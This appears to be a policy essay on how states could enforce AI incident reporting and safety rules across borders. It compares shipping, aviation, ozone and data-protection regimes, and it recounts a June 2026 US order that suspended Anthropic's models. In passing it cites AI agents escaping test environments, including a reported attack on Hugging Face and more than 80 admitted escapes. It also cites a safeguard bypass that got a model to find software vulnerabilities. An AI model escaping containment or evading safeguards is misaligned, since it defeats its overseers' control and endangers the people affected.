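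Cutting the fine from €10 million to €1 million for companies that report a failure could lead them to spend less on preventing one, but the incentive weakens less than the size of the cut implies. At a 20% chance of discovery, a company that would have stayed silent has an expected fine of €2 million, so reporting saves it €1 million. In exchange, the regulator learns what went wrong and can warn others. Keeping the full fine for gross negligence, as aviation does, preserves deterrence for the worst cases. The law can also let victims claim compensation and let regulators use evidence they find independently, so that a company can't use a report to avoid accountability for misconduct.

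A badly drafted rule can discourage the reports it is meant to produce. The penalty for reporting late has to be lower than the penalty for concealing an incident, and the protection for those who report has to bind prosecutors as well as the regulator. A developer that reports an incident under SB 53 may reasonably worry that California will use the report in a lawsuit under its older consumer laws.

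Governments can build this system for companies within their own borders, but doing so between states is much harder. Nobody can fine Russia for its silence about Irkutsk, and no treaty can guarantee that a country will not lose trade after reporting an outbreak. The health regulations can rely only on publicity and offers of help. Publicity works best when journalists or foreign instruments have already found something. Help matters most to countries that need it, and a government that hosts a leading AI developer would need little from the country it was supposed to warn.

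## What has limited national discretion, and whether it would work for AI

Publicity and offers of help leave the decision to act with a government that may prefer to do nothing. Some international regimes have taken part of that decision away by writing rules that outsiders can easily check, letting other states inspect, making market access depend on a state's record, or allowing a group of regulators to overrule a member. Each method has had some success with ships, aircraft, chemicals or personal data, but AI lacks several of the conditions that helped.

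### Rules that are easy to check

Until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its oil would fill some of its empty tanks with seawater as ballast, rinse out others, and dump the oily mixture at sea. The oil left in the tanks was about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, compares two ways MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, tried to stop this. Some rules limited how much oil a captain could discharge, while others made owners install equipment, either separate tanks for ballast or a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Tankers built after 1982 needed both.

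| Rule | How inspectors can detect a breach | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil within 50 miles of the coast | Air and naval patrols | Courts of the state that detects it |
| At most 60 litres of oil per mile further out | Air and naval patrols | Courts of the flag state |
| At most 1/15,000 of cargo capacity per ballast voyage | Port inspectors in oil-exporting states find suspiciously clean tanks | Courts of the detecting state or the flag state |
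| Separate ballast tanks and crude oil washing | Inspection in any port or during construction | The detecting state, which can prosecute or detain the ship |

An average tanker carried about 100,000 tons, so the strictest limit allowed it to discharge less than 7 tons of oil instead of 400. Obeying that limit would have removed about 98% of the pollution. The industry also preferred discharge limits to equipment rules because the limits were cheaper. Careful handling of the oily water could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage, though the saving mattered most to the cargo's owner. Separate ballast tanks added $5 million to a tanker's price and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. Shipping states accepted the equipment rules largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

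Yet according to *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994), the equipment rules produced "dramatically higher levels of compliance". In the chapter titles of a book from the same year, Mitchell (1994) calls the discharge limits "a failed strategy" and the equipment standards "a successful strategy". Both sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same years, so differences between countries cannot explain the gap. Downs and colleagues had warned that good compliance may only mean that a treaty requires little. Here owners obeyed the more expensive rule, although it also carried the stronger penalty.

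A missing ballast tank is much easier to find than a captain pumping out oil at night, far from shore, and a port can hold the ship until the owner fixes the problem. Separate tanks also remove most of the opportunity to discharge oil, because the ballast water never touches it. Mitchell credits all of these features, as well as the use of existing inspections. The equipment rules had them all, so we cannot tell from the comparison which one mattered most.

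Equipment is less reliable when crews can still break the rules despite it. Ships carry separators that clean oily water before it goes overboard, but *The Years of Magic(al) Pipe Thinking*, by the law firm Blank Rome, describes engineers who bypass them and pump the dirty water straight into the sea. The US Coast Guard often learns of this from a whistleblower when the ship reaches an American port, and then looks for false entries in the ship's oil records. In 2002 the OECD estimated that illegal routine discharges still released more than eight times as much oil each year as the Exxon Valdez spill.

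For AI, a ban on models that pose "unacceptable risk" would resemble the discharge limits. The scientists' proposal in October to keep AI systems capable of cyberattacks physically disconnected from outside networks is closer to the ballast tank requirement. An inspector can check for a network connection far more easily than assess how a model will behave, and OpenAI's agents could not have reached Hugging Face from a computer without a connection. A duty to run monitoring software would be closer to the separator requirement, because staff could switch the software off once the inspector had left.

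Equipment rules also require one method even where another would work as well, which was the shipping states' complaint. This is a bigger problem for AI because the technology changes much faster than tanker design. Some tests of AI agents need internet access, so a rule requiring isolation would need exceptions, and developers would have a reason to interpret them too broadly.

### Inspection by another state

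The equipment rules worked partly because port states could enforce them when a ship's flag state did not. Under port state control, a country can inspect and detain ships that enter its ports. According to the National Academies, many countries apply international standards to every visiting ship, including ships from states outside the treaty, and the UN's law of the sea convention confirms that they may. A shipowner therefore gains little by registering in a country that has not joined the treaty. By contrast, companies from countries that have not joined the Anti-Bribery Convention may benefit when their competitors stop paying bribes.

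The International Maritime Organization also audits how well states apply its rules. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, explain that the organization cannot punish a state that does badly, but other countries can turn away or detain that state's ships. The organization describes the possible economic consequences as "serious and far reaching", but this is not a measurement. Port inspectors mainly see the ship and its paperwork, and much less of what happened at sea. That may be why Scandinavian authorities could miss so many accidents despite decades of port inspections.

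Aviation goes further by auditing national regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, checks how well each state supervises its airlines, airports and aircraft, and publishes the results. Its audits cover how states license people and resolve safety problems, as well as their laws. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses countries against ICAO's standards and can restrict airlines from those that fall short.

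In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating, so Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. Because the penalty fell on the airlines, they had a reason to want a better regulator at home. Mexico's recovery suggests that a government will respond to this kind of pressure, but a single case cannot show how often governments do so or whether flying became safer.

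AI is harder to inspect on arrival than an aircraft, which has to land. A model can serve users in Paris while running on computers in California. Internal agents, like the one in the Medicare case, may never reach a foreign market.

Auditing the regulator would suit AI better. Outside auditors could check whether California's Office of Emergency Services has enough staff to read incident reports, whether any authority can demand a developer's logs, and how many incidents officials first learned about from the press. They would not need access to model weights, a requirement that Wilkinson and colleagues think China could not accept. But a bad result would matter only if someone acted on it. Mexico needed the American market, and no country has the same leverage over the United States.

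### Market access in return for compliance

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 on ozone-destroying chemicals is the best-known treaty to penalise outsiders through trade. From 1990, its parties had to stop importing these chemicals from states that had not joined, and from 1993 they had to stop exporting them to those states. The parties later extended the bans to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A state outside the treaty could avoid the bans by showing that it met the same limits. Each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, which gave the remaining states a stronger incentive to join. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

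It is hard to say how much of this the trade bans achieved. Poorer countries also received money and extra time, manufacturers were developing substitutes, and most of the early cuts came before ratification.

Universal membership in the Montreal Protocol did not guarantee compliance. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Both findings relied on measuring stations in other countries that detected the gas, and no comparable stations exist for AI incidents.

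Trager and colleagues propose using trade in a similar way for AI, through an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. A state would have to adopt minimum standards and show that it could enforce them. Members would ban goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states specialised chips. A company's access would therefore depend on how well its government supervised it, whereas companies could satisfy Macron's version of conditional access by accepting a set of principles. The money-laundering assessments similarly score effectiveness separately from law.

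Under the suggested standards, states would license models trained with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They would also license the companies that train large models, as well as data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data-centre operators would report customers training frontier models, giving regulators a source of information other than the developer. This would help less where the developer owns the data centre. Small states could ask the organization to monitor companies for them.

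In the stronger version of the plan, a state must write the trade bans into its own law before it can be certified. Normally, each government hopes that another will bear the cost of punishing a violator. If the bans were automatic, governments that wanted to spare the violator would have to change the rules.

This makes the system strong while the big markets belong to it, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a key state could set off a collapse. Suppose, using invented figures, that meeting the standards costs a host state's developers €20 billion a year, and that certification protects €50 billion in annual profits abroad, €35 billion of it in the EU. The state gains by complying. If the EU leaves and drops its ban, certification protects only €15 billion, which is less than the cost of meeting the standards. If the host state then leaves too, the next government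 has even less reason to stay.

The bans would also be difficult to apply. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Programmers around the world now use American models to write software, so if the United States were uncertified, a strict ban could cover much of the software that members depend on.

Trager and colleagues support the idea by citing Hoffman and colleagues' finding that treaties on trade and finance work best. But that finding mostly concerns agreements *about* trade, such as tariff cuts, so it is much weaker evidence that a trade penalty would make a safety agreement work.

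### When other regulators can overrule the host

EU data protection law lets national regulators overrule the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU office. For many American technology companies, that is the Irish regulator. Before deciding a cross-border case, it must send a draft decision to the other national regulators concerned. If they object and it does not give way, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national regulators, settles the dispute with a binding vote.

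In 2021, Ireland planned to fine the messaging service WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for failing to explain clearly how it used personal data. Other regulators objected, and in July the board told Ireland to reassess and increase the fine. In September, Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million, at least 4.5 times what it had planned. WhatsApp challenged the decision in court.

The other regulators could do this only because Ireland had investigated and had to show them a draft. The board intervened more than two and a half years after the Irish inquiry began in December 2018. In the deterrence formula, the board increased the size of the punishment but not the chance of a case being opened. The board can also order a regulator to widen an investigation, a power the EU's General Court confirmed in January 2025 when it rejected an Irish challenge.

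For the largest AI models, the EU has less need for such a procedure because the AI Office makes the decisions itself. Outside the EU, no board includes both California and Australia, no court could enforce such a board's votes, and the Trump administration would be unlikely to agree to create either.

A host state might accept a weaker duty to explain itself to another country's government when it decides not to act on an incident that affected that country. The AI Office already owes national regulators this kind of explanation. Australia could not use such a duty to overturn a Californian decision, but it could respond to the specific reasons given.

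### What is different about AI

Leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China. This makes checkable rules easier to enforce, because a few companies need far fewer inspectors than the world's tankers or banks. But it weakens conditional access. A port can turn away a bad tanker because another ship will carry the oil, whereas no other country's models could fully replace American and Chinese ones. Developers' interest in the EU's large market can only partly offset this. The concentration also makes collective override very unlikely, because the two governments that would most need to accept it have the most to lose.

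Rivalry between the two hosts also makes inspection harder. Trager and colleagues point out that the great powers broadly agree on air safety and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but that their interests in AI diverge more. The certification plan in their paper therefore leaves contact with developers to domestic regulators, which is another argument for auditing regulators instead of laboratories.

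Serious incidents can also happen during internal testing, before a model is released, as with the Hugging Face attack. An import ban or an inspection of released products would have come too late. Rules on how laboratories run their tests suit this problem better, as does certification, because it covers the development of models as well as their sale.

Export conditions could also apply early, because developers need chips before they can train a model. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips using Dutch machines, so even the United States depends on other countries for them. But Taiwan and the Netherlands rely on American military protection, so they are unlikely to threaten to withhold the chips or machines. American prosecutors could press foreign companies over bribery because the United States was the stronger side, whereas Australia is the weaker side in its dealings with OpenAI.

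The company usually holds the evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI, for example, could have counted the more than 80 escapes that it admitted to California's investigators. This weakens collective override, because other regulators cannot object to how the host regulator handled a case until there is a case file. It also weakens inspection, unless inspectors can demand the logs. Both would work better if companies had to keep complete logs that their staff could not alter.

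Whistleblowers are another source of evidence. In American cases over pollution from ships, courts can award them up to half of the fine. AI engineers, who often own valuable shares in their employer, may need a reward at least as large to come forward.

Finally, governments and developers have no agreed technical measure of how safe a model is. This is a particular problem for certification, because a state that lost its certificate over a disputed test would call the decision political. It matters much less for simple duties. An inspector can check, without measuring a model's safety, whether a company reported an incident within 15 days, kept its logs, or disconnected its test computers from the internet.

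### Eighteen days in June 2026

In June 2026 the American government acted against a domestic developer, Anthropic, without waiting for an agreed measure. On 9 June Anthropic had released two models that share an underlying model. Claude Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the company was ordered to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after 18 days and that general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

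LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the US government used export control powers, which for years had focused on chips and the tools behind AI. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation. The order required no treaty or new statute, and Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The federal government can therefore act against a developer very quickly. If it ignores an incident that harms another country, it cannot convincingly claim that it lacked power over the company.

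The decision was quick, but not necessarily a good one. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it is right that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on such findings.

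It is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a bypass by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

Brad Carson, president of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the government should be able to block dangerous models but had not followed a clear, rules-based process. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* also quotes his warning about "political favoritism". The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls their settlement a fragile truce.

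A common standard could help with this kind of decision by giving a host government criteria that its companies and other countries could check. The standard could limit both hasty action and inaction if the government agreed to be bound by it. An export control is a crude safety measure because it restricts who may use a model but does not make a laboratory isolate its tests or warn the victims of an intrusion. In June, customers outside the United States lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision their own governments had no part in.
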